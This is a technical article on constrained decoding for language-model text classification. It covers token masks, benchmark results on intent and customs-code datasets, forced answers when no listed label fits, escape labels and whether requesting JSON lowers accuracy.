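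$$q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \cdot c(y_1 \dots y_t).$$

Here $c$ is that chance. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) derives the rule from Bayes' theorem. In the example, "card" gets a weight of $0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.06$ and "transfer" gets $0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.36$. Dividing each weight by their sum, 0.42, gives the 0.143 and 0.857. The ordinary mask treats $c$ as 1 for any token that could lead to a valid answer, however unlikely that is.

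Calculating $c$ exactly for program code or long JSON would mean adding up the probabilities of an enormous number of possible endings, so Park and colleagues estimate it from repeated samples. Their algorithm, ASAp, starts as an ordinary mask. If the first draw in the example is "card lost", ASAp lowers $c$ for "card" from 1 to 0.1, because only 0.1 of the probability after "card" was on a permitted word. On the next draw, the chance of "card lost" is $0.06 / 0.46 \approx 13\%$. Once ASAp has also drawn "transfer failed" and corrected $c$ for "transfer" to 0.9, the chance matches the exact value of 14.3%.

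ASAp converges much more slowly on realistic tasks. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples from Mistral-7B for each problem, most of which required a short program, and the results were mixed. On one problem, ASAp produced a correct program 1,588 times and the ordinary mask 12 times. On another, where ASAp converged slowly, it was correct 69 times and the mask 363 times. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) calls the method inefficient in practice because it can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge.

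Learning the correction in advance takes less computation. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model for each grammar on 1,000 unmasked outputs to predict whether an answer would be valid. On short formulas, their correction brought the distribution four to five times closer to the target than the mask alone, at nearly the same speed. However, they measured closeness to the model's own probabilities and did not test whether more answers were correct.

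A classifier with a short label list can avoid these approximations. For Banking77, the software can calculate the probability that the model writes each of the 77 labels in full, then divide each probability by their sum. This requires access to the token probabilities and some extra computation for each message.

It is less clear whether the bank should condition on whole labels. Doing so preserves the model's relative probabilities for the listed labels, but it discards the evidence from invented ones. In the example, the model's most probable answer was "card arrival", so the message is probably about a card. If the bank files undelivered cards under "card lost", the ordinary mask is right more often, because it passes the probability of "card arrival" to a label that also starts with "card". This advantage disappears if labels that start the same way have little else in common. Park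 and colleagues' mixed results also suggest that staying closer to the model's probabilities doesn't always produce more correct answers.

### Greedy decoding and the parser

The proof by Nguyen and colleagues covers sampling, but most of their tests used greedy decoding, as many classifiers do. Greedy decoding has a stronger guarantee that holds for each answer, not just on average.

Suppose a model that always picks the most probable token writes exactly the right label and stops, without a mask. Adding a mask won't change this output if the mask permits the tokens the model uses to spell the label. Removing other tokens and rescaling the rest doesn't change the order of those that remain, so the model's original choice is still the most probable at every step. Xu and Bouyarmane's tree permits these tokens because it works with characters, while a tree built from one fixed division of each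 label into tokens might not.

The same argument applies to a wrong label that is on the list, so the mask does not correct such errors. Under greedy decoding, it changes only the invalid answers. In the earlier bank example, the 940 valid answers out of 1,000 stay the same, so accuracy cannot fall below 80%.

This guarantee fails with a lenient parser, because the mask can then turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose the bank's list includes "card late" and "card lost", and without a mask the model answers "card delivery late". A parser that accepts approximate spellings reads this as "card late", which is right. With the mask, the model writes "card" but cannot continue with "delivery". If the probabilities after "card" were 0.60 for "delivery", 0.25 for "lost" and 0.15 for "late", the model writes "card lost" instead.

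The same thing can happen with sampling. In the first example, a parser that converted "delivery problem" to "card late" would raise accuracy without the mask from 30% to 70%, above the 50% accuracy with the mask.

In Xu and Bouyarmane's same-prompt comparison, which used greedy decoding, masking invalid tokens lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 72.4% to 63.0% on CLINC150, a collection of user requests with 150 intents. Accuracy could not have fallen if they had used strict matching and every correct label was on the list. But they matched the unmasked answers to the list by approximate spelling, so the mask probably blocked some answers that had counted as correct. This may explain the drop, though they did not test it.

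Even a fairly strict parser can cause the problem. The one in *LeanReviewBench* would accept "card late" with a capital letter or a leading space, but a mask that permits only "card late" would block both forms at the first token. An engineer can avoid this by adding every form the parser accepts to the mask and converting the output to one spelling afterwards.

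## Experiments that force the answer onto the label list

In 2026, researchers tested constrained decoding on customer messages, questions, reviews and customs codes, keeping the prompt fixed. Accuracy rose by as much as 35 points on some tasks and fell by as much as 16 on others. Most of the gains came where the model's answers were often unusable without the constraint, and most of the losses came where the constraint blocked a form of answer that the model tended to give.

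### Six models and four label lists

Xu and Bouyarmane tested six open models on the public datasets Banking77, CLINC150, TREC and MASSIVE. TREC sorts questions into 42 types, with labels such as LOC:city, and MASSIVE has 59 intents, such as play_music. The prompt listed the labels, separated by commas, and told the model to output only the chosen option.

Without the mask, at least 95% of answers were valid in only 8 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, and four of those were with Gemma3 12B. The table shows accuracy for five of the models, first without the mask and then with it.

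| Accuracy (%) | TREC | MASSIVE | Banking77 | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.3 → 23.7 | 53.4 → 53.8 | 4.8 → 24.8 | 8.8 → 32.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.0 → 37.6 | 65.7 → 69.5 | 48.4 → 53.4 | 64.4 → 65.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.3 → 41.6 | 74.6 → 74.6 | 48.8 → 56.8 | 72.4 → 63.0 |
| Gemma3 12B | 63.6 → 63.7 | 77.3 → 76.8 | 71.6 → 71.6 | 87.6 → 83.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67.5 → 72.9 | 76.8 → 79.3 | 78.2 → 81.3 | 79.7 → 77.0 |

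The mask raised accuracy in 14 of these 20 comparisons, left it unchanged in two and lowered it in four. Three of the four decreases were on CLINC150.

Xu and Bouyarmane summarise their results more favourably, reporting that constrained decoding had the best accuracy in 21 of 24 cases. They include runs in which the model reasoned before answering, and they count a case as a win if either masked run beats both unmasked ones. Qwen3-8B on CLINC150 counts as a win because it scored 73.8% with reasoning and the mask, although without reasoning the mask lowered its accuracy by 9.4 points.

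The largest gains in the table came from Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model. The mask made this weak classifier return more correct labels, but also many more incorrect ones. On Banking77, only 6.6% of its unmasked answers were valid. Out of 1,000 messages, it would label 48 correctly and 18 incorrectly without a mask, and the parser would reject the other 934. With the mask, it would label 248 correctly and 752 incorrectly, and the parser would reject none.

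### Letting the model reason first

In a second set of runs, the model first wrote up to 300 tokens of reasoning without a mask. It then received a new prompt containing that reasoning and produced a label, with or without the mask. The mask helped in 17 of the 20 comparisons for the same five models. The average gain was about 10 points, compared with about 4 when the model answered directly.

Reasoning often made the unmasked answers harder to parse. On TREC, Qwen3-8B with reasoning gave a valid label only 58.3% of the time without the mask and scored 37.9%. With the mask, it scored 63.1%. If the mask left the valid answers unchanged, it corrected an estimated 60% of the invalid ones.

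| Model and dataset | Valid without mask | Accuracy without → with mask | Valid answers that were right | Repaired answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, Banking77, direct | 6.6% | 4.8% → 24.8% | 73% | 21% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, CLINC150, direct | 10.4% | 8.8% → 32.8% | 85% | 27% |
| Mistral 7B, TREC, direct | 42.5% | 23.0% → 37.6% | 54% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B, TREC, after reasoning | 58.3% | 37.9% → 63.1% | 65% | 60% |
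| Gemma3 12B, TREC, after reasoning | 36.6% | 22.9% → 58.2% | 63% | 56% |

In the two runs with reasoning, the repaired answers were right almost as often as those that were valid from the start. These models had probably chosen a question type but had not written it as one of the labels, so the mask only corrected the form. In the three direct runs, the repaired answers were right far less often. The models apparently did worst on the texts where they also failed to give a valid label.

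The mask can also change whether reasoning helps. Reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on Banking77 from 48.8% to 37.6% without the mask, but raised it from 56.8% to 61.0% with the mask. Xu and Bouyarmane recommend reasoning followed by a masked answer whenever the list has more than 50 labels. Their results support this for the two Qwen models, which did better with reasoning on all four datasets when the mask was used. Mistral 7B and gpt-oss-20b did worse with reasoning on all four, even with the mask.

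### Why accuracy fell on CLINC150

Qwen3-8B's drop from 72.4% to 63.0% is too large to be noise, since accuracy varied by only two or three points across the five runs. Such a drop can't happen with greedy decoding and strict scoring, so the most likely cause is the fuzzy matching used to score the unmasked answers.

The Gemma3 12B results are the best evidence that the matching mattered. After reasoning, the model gave a valid answer to 100% of the CLINC150 requests without a mask, but adding the mask lowered its accuracy from 86.0% to 80.8%. So some of those "valid" answers must have contained text that the mask forbids.

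The prompt's ending may also have contributed. The prompt ends with "Answer:", after which a model usually writes a space, but a mask built from the bare labels blocks a leading space. Xu and Bouyarmane could separate these explanations by rescoring the same unmasked answers with exact matching.

Cook and Song tested the same model on the same dataset and required the exact label, which provides a partial check. With their prompt, the mask changed 0.02% of Qwen3-8B's answers from wrong to right and 0.05% from right to wrong, so the mask itself does not seem to harm this model on CLINC150. But the prompts were different, so the scoring rule may not be the only reason.

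### Models that already give valid labels

Cook and Song tested eleven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on five datasets, which had 3 to 151 labels. They used greedy decoding for the main comparison and did not let the models reason. Across the nine models other than the two small Llamas, average accuracy was 72.4% without a mask and 72.3% with one. In 43 of the 45 combinations of these models and datasets, the mask changed fewer than 0.4% of answers in either direction.

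The mask could correct few answers because Gemma 4 models rarely gave unreadable ones without it. Their failure rates ranged from 0.22% for the smallest model to 0.01% for the largest. Even older models did well with this prompt. Qwen3-8B gained 8 points from the mask on Banking77 in Xu and Bouyarmane's test and 0.03 points in Cook and Song's. Cook and Song's prompt described the task at length, put each label on its own line and repeated the list just before the answer, which may have prevented most of the failures that the mask corrected in Xu and Bouyarmane's test.

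The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, was the exception. It lost about 10 points on Banking77, where the mask corrected 1.66% of its answers and made 11.59% wrong. Cook and Song's parser searched for a label anywhere in the output, so it accepted labels with a bullet point, the word "Answer:" or bold type in front of them. The mask allowed none of these. A model that would otherwise start with a bullet must choose among words it gave very little probability, and the most probable of those may not start the label it would have written after the bullet.

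With the mask, average accuracy fell from 72.3% to 71.5% when the prompt asked for JSON, and Llama 3.2 1B lost 16 points on Banking77. In these runs the software also wrote the opening of the JSON object, copying the form the model had used in three sample answers, so part of the loss may come from the fixed opening.

Cook and Song also replaced the labels with letters, which lowered accuracy by 5 to 6 points on average in plain text, with or without a mask. Gemma 4 31B lost less than one point, while Llama 3.2 3B lost about 15.

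### Using the mask to measure confidence

A masked classifier never gives an invalid answer that could alert the bank to a problem, but the bank can check the label probabilities instead. Cook and Song calculated the probability of each whole label, given that the answer was on the label list, and used the winning label's probability as the confidence score. On their datasets, this method had the same average accuracy as the ordinary token-by-token mask, 72.3%, probably because the models gave invalid labels little probability.

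They compared this with other ways of getting a confidence score, using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An uninformative confidence score has an AUROC of 0.5.

| Source of the confidence score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Share of 10 random samples that agree | 0.569 |
| Model states a percentage after its answer | 0.658 |
| Model judges its own answer true or false, and the software reads the probability of "True" | 0.741 |
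| Probability of each whole label | 0.764 |

An AUROC of 0.764 means that a wrong answer ranks above a right one in almost a quarter of pairs. The bank could send the least certain messages to a clerk, but some errors would get through. When the models rated their confidence on a five-step scale after answering, their average confidence was closer to their accuracy, but the ratings were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.636).

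A long label has a lower total probability because it has more tokens, so some researchers divide the log-probability by the number of tokens. Suppose one label is a single token with probability 0.6. Another starts with a token of probability 0.3, followed by four tokens that are practically certain because no other label starts that way. The averages are $\ln 0.6 \approx -0.51$ and $\ln 0.3 / 5 \approx -0.24$, so the less probable label gets the higher score. With JSON output, this correction lowered average accuracy from 71.3% to 68.1%, and Gemma 4 E4B's accuracy from 69.6% to 50.8%.

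Cook and Song's solution is to score only the tokens where the model had a choice. That brought accuracy back to 71.5%. It also cut the generation steps needed to score every label by 96% for Banking77 and 92% for CLINC150.

### Customs codes and the wrong tokens

When the labels are codes rather than intents, the prompt often doesn't list them. In *Trie Constraints and Hierarchy-Aware Semantic Alignment for HS Code Prediction*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) asked eleven small models for the six-digit customs code of goods arriving at the Port of Busan. There are 5,612 such codes. The first two digits give one of 96 chapters, the first four a heading, and all six the exact category. The prompt described the model as an expert and asked for a six-digit code without listing any, so the model had to know the codes from training. Without a mask, the models produced both text that was not a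 code and six-digit codes that don't exist.

The researchers then added a mask that allowed only digits leading to a real code. Average accuracy on the full code fell from 14.02% to 11.30%, but the effect differed between models.

| Models | Accuracy without mask | Accuracy with mask |
|---|---|---|
| Six Qwen and Gemma models | 17.4% | 19.9% |
| Three Llama models, Phi-4-mini and a DeepSeek model | 10.0% | 0.9% |

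All six models in the first group improved, with Gemma-2-9B rising from 21.77% to 31.32%. Kim and colleagues traced most of the collapse in the second group to the way models split numbers into tokens. Qwen and Gemma write one digit at a time. Llama and Phi usually use tokens of several digits, so they would write 401110, the code for new car tyres, as "401" and "110". The mask allowed only single digits, which blocked these longer tokens. The DeepSeek model writes single digits, but its developers trained it to reason before answering, and the mask forced it to start with the code.

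Kim and colleagues conclude that a mask works only with fine-tuning (further training on the task). The Qwen and Gemma results suggest a simpler condition: the mask must allow whatever tokens the model would use to spell the code, as Xu and Bouyarmane's tree does. For the DeepSeek model, the software could apply the mask only after the reasoning ends.

Fine-tuning raised the masked models' average accuracy to 62.65%, compared with 27.65% for a conventional classifier with one output per code, built on the same models. The researchers did not test fine-tuned models without a mask, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the mask. The port had no official codes for these goods, so the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers as the correct ones, and the scores measure how often a small model agrees with a larger one.

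The masked probabilities also indicated how likely a code was to be right. In the best fine-tuned model, when the last digit had a probability of at least 99%, the code was right 90% of the time. Below 50%, it was right 37% of the time. One shipment was described only as "neckbones", without the animal. The model gave the chapter for meat a probability near 100%, but the probability fell to 38% at the digit that separates the kinds of meat. In such cases, a port could keep the reliable first digits and ask a person for the rest. Cutting codes off where the probability fell below 60% shortened 1,017 of the test codes. This removed wrong digits from 508 of them and right digits from 360.

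### How long the list can be

A mask is most attractive for long code lists, because models can easily make up plausible codes that a clerk can't spot at a glance. However, commercial services may reject long lists. The limit is about 120 values at Google Gemini and 1,000 at OpenAI, and Xu and Bouyarmane infer a limit of about 200 at Anthropic from a 180-second cap on schema preparation.

OpenAI's current documentation confirms the limit of 1,000, which applies to the whole schema. It also limits any single field with more than 250 permitted values to a total of 15,000 characters across those values. The labels in Banking77 average about 20 characters, so a list of labels that long would reach the second limit at around 735 labels.

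These limits change over time. *500 Enums Limitation in Structured Output*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message for a schema with 520 values, which was rejected because the maximum was then 500. The commercial classifier Jev, which Cook and Song used for comparison, accepts up to 255 labels.

The 5,612 customs codes exceed all of these limits, as do the 74,719 diagnosis codes that American hospitals use. One way around this is to ask for the code in steps, starting with the customs chapter, since there are only 96. But a wrong chapter makes the final code wrong. Qwen-2.5-14B, the best of Kim and colleagues' models without fine-tuning, chose the right chapter 75% of the time, so it could get at most about 75% of the full codes right this way.

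An organisation that runs its own model can avoid the limits. Xu and Bouyarmane prepared a tree for 100,000 labels in 67 milliseconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for a widely used general-purpose program. With a list of 1,000 tool names and 256 requests at a time, their system answered about twice as many requests per second as the same model without a mask. The masked answers stopped as soon as the label was complete, averaging 3.2 tokens instead of 8.7.

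It is less clear that longer lists lead to more invalid answers. Xu and Bouyarmane advise practitioners that validity without a mask approaches zero above 1,000 labels, but their own test with tool names does not show this. In 100 requests at each length, Qwen3-8B gave valid answers 97% of the time with 500 names, 84% with 1,000, 89% with 2,000 and 98% with 5,000. The word lists they describe can form only 1,100 different names, so it is unclear what the lists of 2,000 and 5,000 contained.

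Accuracy is the bigger problem with very long lists. On the full list of diagnosis codes, the general-purpose software timed out, while Xu and Bouyarmane's system returned a real code every time, but none was correct. On a list of 1,500 made-up product names, their system's accuracy was 4%.

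## Tests in which no listed label is correct

A mask guarantees a label from the list, but the proof that it cannot lower expected accuracy assumes that the list contains the right label, which it often doesn't. If a customer asks when the branch opens, card_late, card_lost and transfer_failed are all wrong, but the mask still makes the model pick one. A **forced answer** is a label from the list given to a text that none of the labels fits. The parser accepts forced answers, so they never lower the validity rate. Researchers measure them by deleting the right label from the list and checking what the model does instead.

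### The deleted-label experiment

*LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* (2024) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models labelled 1,000 Banking77 messages, answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions about children's stories, and picked the missing equation in 1,049 passages from scientific papers. The researchers then deleted the correct option and tried three prompts. In the first, they added "none-of-them" to the list. In the second, they left the list as it was but instructed the model to return "none-of-them" if no option was correct. In the third, they gave no hint, so they read the answers by hand and accepted any that rejected the options or supplied the deleted one.

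| Correct answers (%) | Right label listed | Deleted, escape label | Deleted, instruction | Deleted, no hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77, GPT-4o | 69.4 | 1.8 | 6.2 | 1.6 |
| Banking77, Claude 3 Opus | 65.8 | 0.9 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| Banking77, Llama 3 8B | 42.5 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 8.5 |
| Stories, GPT-4o | 98.7 | 80.2 | 80.4 | 41.3 |
| Stories, Claude 3 Opus | 98.3 | 49.8 | 62.2 | 60.3 |
| Stories, Llama 3 8B | 94.2 | 43.1 | 3.8 | 50.1 |
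| Stories, four people | 100 | 96 | 97 | 93 |

The researchers combined these results in a score called OmniAccuracy, the average of the accuracy with the right label listed and the mean accuracy of the three prompts without it. For GPT-4o on Banking77, this gives

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(69.4 + \frac{1.8 + 6.2 + 1.6}{3}\right) = 36.3.$$

The score gives half its weight to texts that fit no label, so it is a poor estimate of accuracy for a bank that receives few such messages.

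The Banking77 figures probably overstate the problem. Some intents are so similar that a second label may fit after the researchers delete the correct one. GPT-4o also mislabelled about 31% of the messages when the right label was available, and it would probably have mislabelled those anyway. But these two effects are unlikely to explain a fall in accuracy from 69.4% to 6.2% or less.

Without a hint, a model could do no better than invent a label. When the researchers deleted the right answer, "Rick", from the options for a story question, some models wrote "C. Rick", although option C was Stephanie. A parser that reads only the letter would record Stephanie as a valid answer, and a mask would stop the model from writing "Rick". On Banking77, Llama 3 sometimes wrote the missing label with underscores even after the researchers had replaced every underscore in the prompt with a hyphen, so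 it had probably seen the dataset in training.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

Newer models more often detect that the correct answer is missing. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) deleted the right option from ten-option mathematics questions. They let the models reason before answering and told them that a wrong answer would lose a point, that ABSTAIN would carry no penalty, and that they should abstain if no choice was correct.

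Their design also avoids the two problems with the Banking77 figures. They left out 72 of 1,237 questions because another option could also be right, such as a ratio question that listed both 1:4 and 15:60, and 47 more because the answer key looked wrong. They also reported forced answers separately for questions that a model had solved in all three earlier runs with the right option present.

| Model | Accuracy with the right option listed | Forced answers on questions it had solved |
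|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.5% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 95.3% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 78.1% | 45.5% |

The wording of the instruction made a large difference. With "If none of the given choices is correct, answer ABSTAIN", Gemini 3 Flash gave forced answers to 9.1% of the questions it had solved. With "If you are unsure, answer ABSTAIN", the rate was 32.5%, about the same as when the prompt only explained the scoring. Raising the penalty from half a point to two points had almost no effect.

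Mathematics is probably an easy case, because a model can calculate the answer and check it against the options. On 340 mixed-subject questions, GPT-5 mini gave forced answers to 42.2% of the ones it had solved. A customer message has no answer to calculate, so forced answers may be at least as common when models assign labels.

### Similar labels are harder to reject

Models are much more likely to reject a list when the remaining labels are unrelated to the text. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, Munot (2026) tested three commercial decision models, which return a probability for each listed choice instead of writing text. One was Jev, the classifier that Cook and Song used for comparison. Munot removed every correct choice, added "none of the above", and counted how often each model selected it.

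| Choices left on the list | Jev | Liquid d1 | GPT-6 Luna Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tools picked at random | 95% | 98% | 93% |
| Text passages picked at random | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Passages on the same subject that don't answer the question | 84% | 88% | 79% |
| Articles of the European Convention on Human Rights, for cases with no violation | 37% | 7% | 17% |

The court cases are closest to ordinary text classification because the model reads the facts and picks from ten fixed articles. Another difficulty is that the model has to predict what the judges decided.

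The same pattern appears in image classification. In *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets* (2025), every model chose "none of the above" more often when the true class was missing than when it was listed. But when the listed classes were plausible, most models guessed one of them.

Some results look much better than the Banking77 ones, perhaps because a request about a completely different subject is easier to spot than one whose own label is missing while a similar label remains. CLINC150 includes 1,000 test requests that fit none of its 150 intents. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026), Claude identified 85.6% of them without any examples, compared with 58.1% for a classifier trained on the dataset.

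Shorter lists also seem to help. In *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025), all the language models got better at detecting messages that fit none of the listed intents after the researchers shortened the list.

A model's confidence does not reliably drop when no listed label is correct. When Munot offered no "none of the above" option, Jev and Liquid d1 chose a label from every list. Their average confidence was 0.83 and 0.87 on the court cases with no violation, but on cases with exactly one violated article, their confidence matched their accuracy to within 1 to 3 points on average. Like masked probabilities, these scores show only which listed choice fits best. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) tested models on questions about videos and found that their confidence barely changed after the right answer was removed.

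GPT-6 Luna Decisions refused to answer for 46% of the lists made up entirely of random choices. Those refusals would lower its validity rate, although refusing was the right response.

### What an escape label costs

An escape label can reduce forced answers, but the model may also use it for texts that fit a listed label. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, measured both effects on questions about long passages. They removed the right answer from 40% of the questions. In one version, the instruction allowed the model to answer "none", and in another, the listed options included "none of these".

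| Model | Forced answers, instruction only | Forced answers, printed escape label | Answerable questions declined, printed escape label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.0% | 10.3% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17.3% | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 49.7% | 33.7% | 13.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 57.2% | 44.0% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.7% | 52.2% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.5% | 45.7% | 18.9% |

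The printed label reduced forced answers for all eleven models tested. The models answered with little or no reasoning, so they might do better if they could reason first.

Qwen3-8B chose a wrong option for 97.5% of the questions that had no correct one, even though the instruction allowed it to answer "none". A mask kept all its answers in the required form, so the validity rate did not reflect these errors. Removing the mask changed the model's scores by at most 0.4 points, so the mask was not the cause.

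Suppose the bank has 1,000 messages, 100 of which fit no label, and its model makes mistakes at Qwen3-8B's rates. Without an escape label, all 100 get a wrong label. With one, about 54 of them go to the escape label, but so do about 170 of the 900 messages that fit a listed label. The clerk receives about 224 messages, roughly three-quarters of which had a correct label on the list.

Let $u$ be the share of texts that fit no label, $f$ the rate of forced answers with the escape label, and $a$ the share of fitting texts that wrongly go to it. The escape label is sure to raise accuracy if

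$$u(1-f) > (1-u)\,a, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad u > \frac{a}{a + 1 - f}.$$

At Qwen3-8B's rates, $u$ must be above 26%, and at Gemini 3.8 Flash's, above 17%. Accuracy can also rise when $u$ is lower, because the model would have mislabelled some of the texts that fit a label anyway. But accuracy is a crude measure here, because it scores a message sent to a clerk no higher than a card cancelled by mistake.

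A better comparison uses the cost of each outcome. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026), a study of content moderation, sets the cost of a human review at about 64% of the cost of an undetected error. At that ratio, a review is worthwhile only if the model would have been wrong more than 64% of the time. In the bank's pile of 224 messages, the model would have been wrong on at least the 54 that fit no label. Reviewing the pile would be worthwhile if the model would also have mislabelled about 90 or more of the other 170.

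### What "unclear" means

A model is more likely to misuse an escape label that the prompt doesn't define. In *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), models used a codebook to classify statements that claim or share credit, but the codebook didn't specify whether the credit had to be explicit. A Llama model required explicit credit and therefore put too many statements in the fallback category, "Descriptive". A Gemma model interpreted the codebook differently and mistook shared credit for self-credit.

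Names like "vague" and "neutral" cause similar trouble. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) examined 34 test sets on which Jev did worse than an earlier method. The most common cause, on 18 of them, was a rule that human annotators had followed but the label's name didn't state. The bank would therefore do better with "the message is about none of the listed problems" than with "unclear". This also matches Kim and Jung's finding about instructions.

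"Unclear" can also mean either that the text lacks the information needed to choose or that the definitions don't cover the case. Bachar and colleagues gave their models four possible answers: no, yes, inconclusive evidence and inconclusive definition. The researchers propose sending cases with inconclusive evidence to senior reviewers and using those with an inconclusive definition to improve the moderation policy.

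Bachar and colleagues' models used the two inconclusive labels for under 5% of the data, so overuse was not the problem. On the video dataset, 10 to 20% of the models' answers were wrong, so more than half of the errors must have been a plain yes or no. Bachar and colleagues also trained a small model to decide which answers a person should check. Costs rose when they withheld the inconclusive labels from it, especially for two Gemini models. They withheld both labels together, so this doesn't show whether having two separate labels helped.

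A large number of "inconclusive" results can come from invalid or badly formatted answers rather than from a model overusing an escape label. Madhavan, Antonie and Scott (2025), in *FLARE*, had GPT-4 Turbo sort 900 election-related texts into six kinds of manipulation, such as conspiracy and trolling. They assigned "Inconclusive" themselves when none of six runs gave a valid label in the required format. They describe it as the model's own answer when it was unsure, but the prompt they print doesn't offer that label.

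Some of the answers treated as failures were probably right. For a text praising innovation in Tennessee, the model's answers included "Not Applicable" and "This text does not contain any manipulation". The researchers counted this as a parsing error, although none of the six labels seems to fit the text.

The Tennessee text failed under a prompt with worked examples. Under the plain prompt, only 13 of the 900 texts ended up as "Inconclusive", and in all 13 cases the model gave no response. The plain prompt therefore apparently produced a manipulation label for the Tennessee text in at least one run. This prompt had the lowest failure rate of the three in the study, but its results may have included more forced answers.

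### A programmer's fix

An escape label can also help when the task is to find something that may not be there. A programmer sent each file in a codebase to Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked for the API definitions in it. An API here means an address where other programs can send requests. The model also listed files that only tested or used an API, and many rewordings of the prompt, some very explicit, didn't stop it.

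The programmer then went back to a simple prompt and added a field with five permitted values: TEST, API_USAGE, API_DEFINITION, DOCUMENTATION and OTHER. They kept only the files labeled API_DEFINITION, which were exactly the ones they wanted.

This is one person's account of one codebase, with no count of errors before or after and no sign of a check for missed definitions. It also doesn't show that OTHER made the difference, because most of the unwanted files were tests or uses of an API, which now had their own labels. The case is a good reason to try the idea, which adds just one field, but the bank can't use it to estimate how much improvement to expect.

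### Testing your own classifier

A validity rate of 100% is compatible with a wrong label on every text that fits no category. Anyone with a few hundred labelled texts can measure the problem by deleting labels:

1. Run the classifier several times with the full list, and keep about 200 texts that it labels correctly every time. On other texts, a forced answer may only mean that the model misread the text.
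2. For each text, delete the right label from the list, the definitions, the worked examples and the mask or schema. Keep the escape label if there is one.
3. Have a person read the remaining labels and drop any text that another label also fits.
4. Run the classifier again and count how many texts get a label from the list other than the escape label. Read the answers that the parser rejects, because an invented label or a remark that nothing fits is a success here.
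5. Run the full list, including the escape label, on a fresh random sample of labelled texts, and count how many that fit a label go to the escape label. The texts from step 1 won't work for this, because the classifier got all of them right.

If the bank finds 60 forced answers in 200 texts, the rate is 30%, with a margin of error from about 24% to 37%. To estimate the number of wrong labels, the bank also needs to know how many real messages fit none of the labels, which it can estimate by reading a random sample. If 5% of messages fit none, about 1.5% of all messages would get a wrong label that the parser accepts.

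This estimate may be too high, because deleting only one label leaves similar ones on the list. A message unlike any listed label, such as a question about opening hours, is easier to reject. The bank can repeat the test with the similar labels deleted too. The two results give a rough range for real messages, some of which will be close to a listed label and some not.

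## Experiments on whether asking for JSON lowers accuracy

Programs that act on a label usually want it in JSON. Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about whether this lowers accuracy, partly because many of them measured two changes as one: asking for JSON in the prompt and enforcing it with a mask. Suppose a model is right on a share $a$ of questions in plain text, $b$ when the prompt asks for JSON, and $c$ when a mask also enforces it. The total loss is

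$$a - c = (a - b) + (b - c),$$

where $a - b$ is the cost of the request and $b - c$ the cost of enforcement. Either can be negative, in which case the change helps.

### The 2024 experiments

In *Let Me Speak Freely*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared plain-language answers with answers under three levels of format restriction. The strictest was JSON mode. A looser one only asked in the prompt for JSON, XML or YAML (the last two are also formats for structured data), with one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. In the loosest, the model answered in ordinary language and then converted its answer to the required format in a second step.

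Each model received nine versions of every prompt, combining three wordings of the task with three wordings of the format instructions. Claude 3 Haiku extracted the final answer from each response. The table shows average accuracy with plain-text answers and with a request for JSON. The mathematics column uses GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and the other four tasks are classification.

| Accuracy (%) | School mathematics | Diagnosis, 49 diseases | Finance, 5 topics | Sports, plausible or not | Stereotypes |
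|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 → 89.2 | 41.6 → 60.3 | 63.5 → 65.2 | 79.9 → 78.9 | 68.6 → 70.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 → 49.3 | 44.1 → 55.5 | 63.0 → 64.0 | 67.2 → 80.0 | 72.7 → 70.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 → 23.4 | 33.8 → 52.0 | 62.0 → 63.7 | 77.8 → 78.7 | 61.1 → 49.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 74.7 → 48.9 | 12.0 → 23.4 | 60.3 → 57.7 | 69.5 → 73.4 | 65.3 → 39.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86.5 → 84.2 | 22.9 → 53.0 | 70.0 → 70.2 | 76.1 → 72.7 | 69.8 → 65.6 |

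Three of the five models lost between 26 and 63 points on school mathematics. On classification, though, asking for JSON raised accuracy in 13 of 20 comparisons, and JSON mode beat plain text in 9 of 12. Every model did better on the diagnoses when asked for JSON, and Gemini reached 84.9% in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that plain-language answers contain distractions that make the label harder to extract, while JSON narrows the possible answers.

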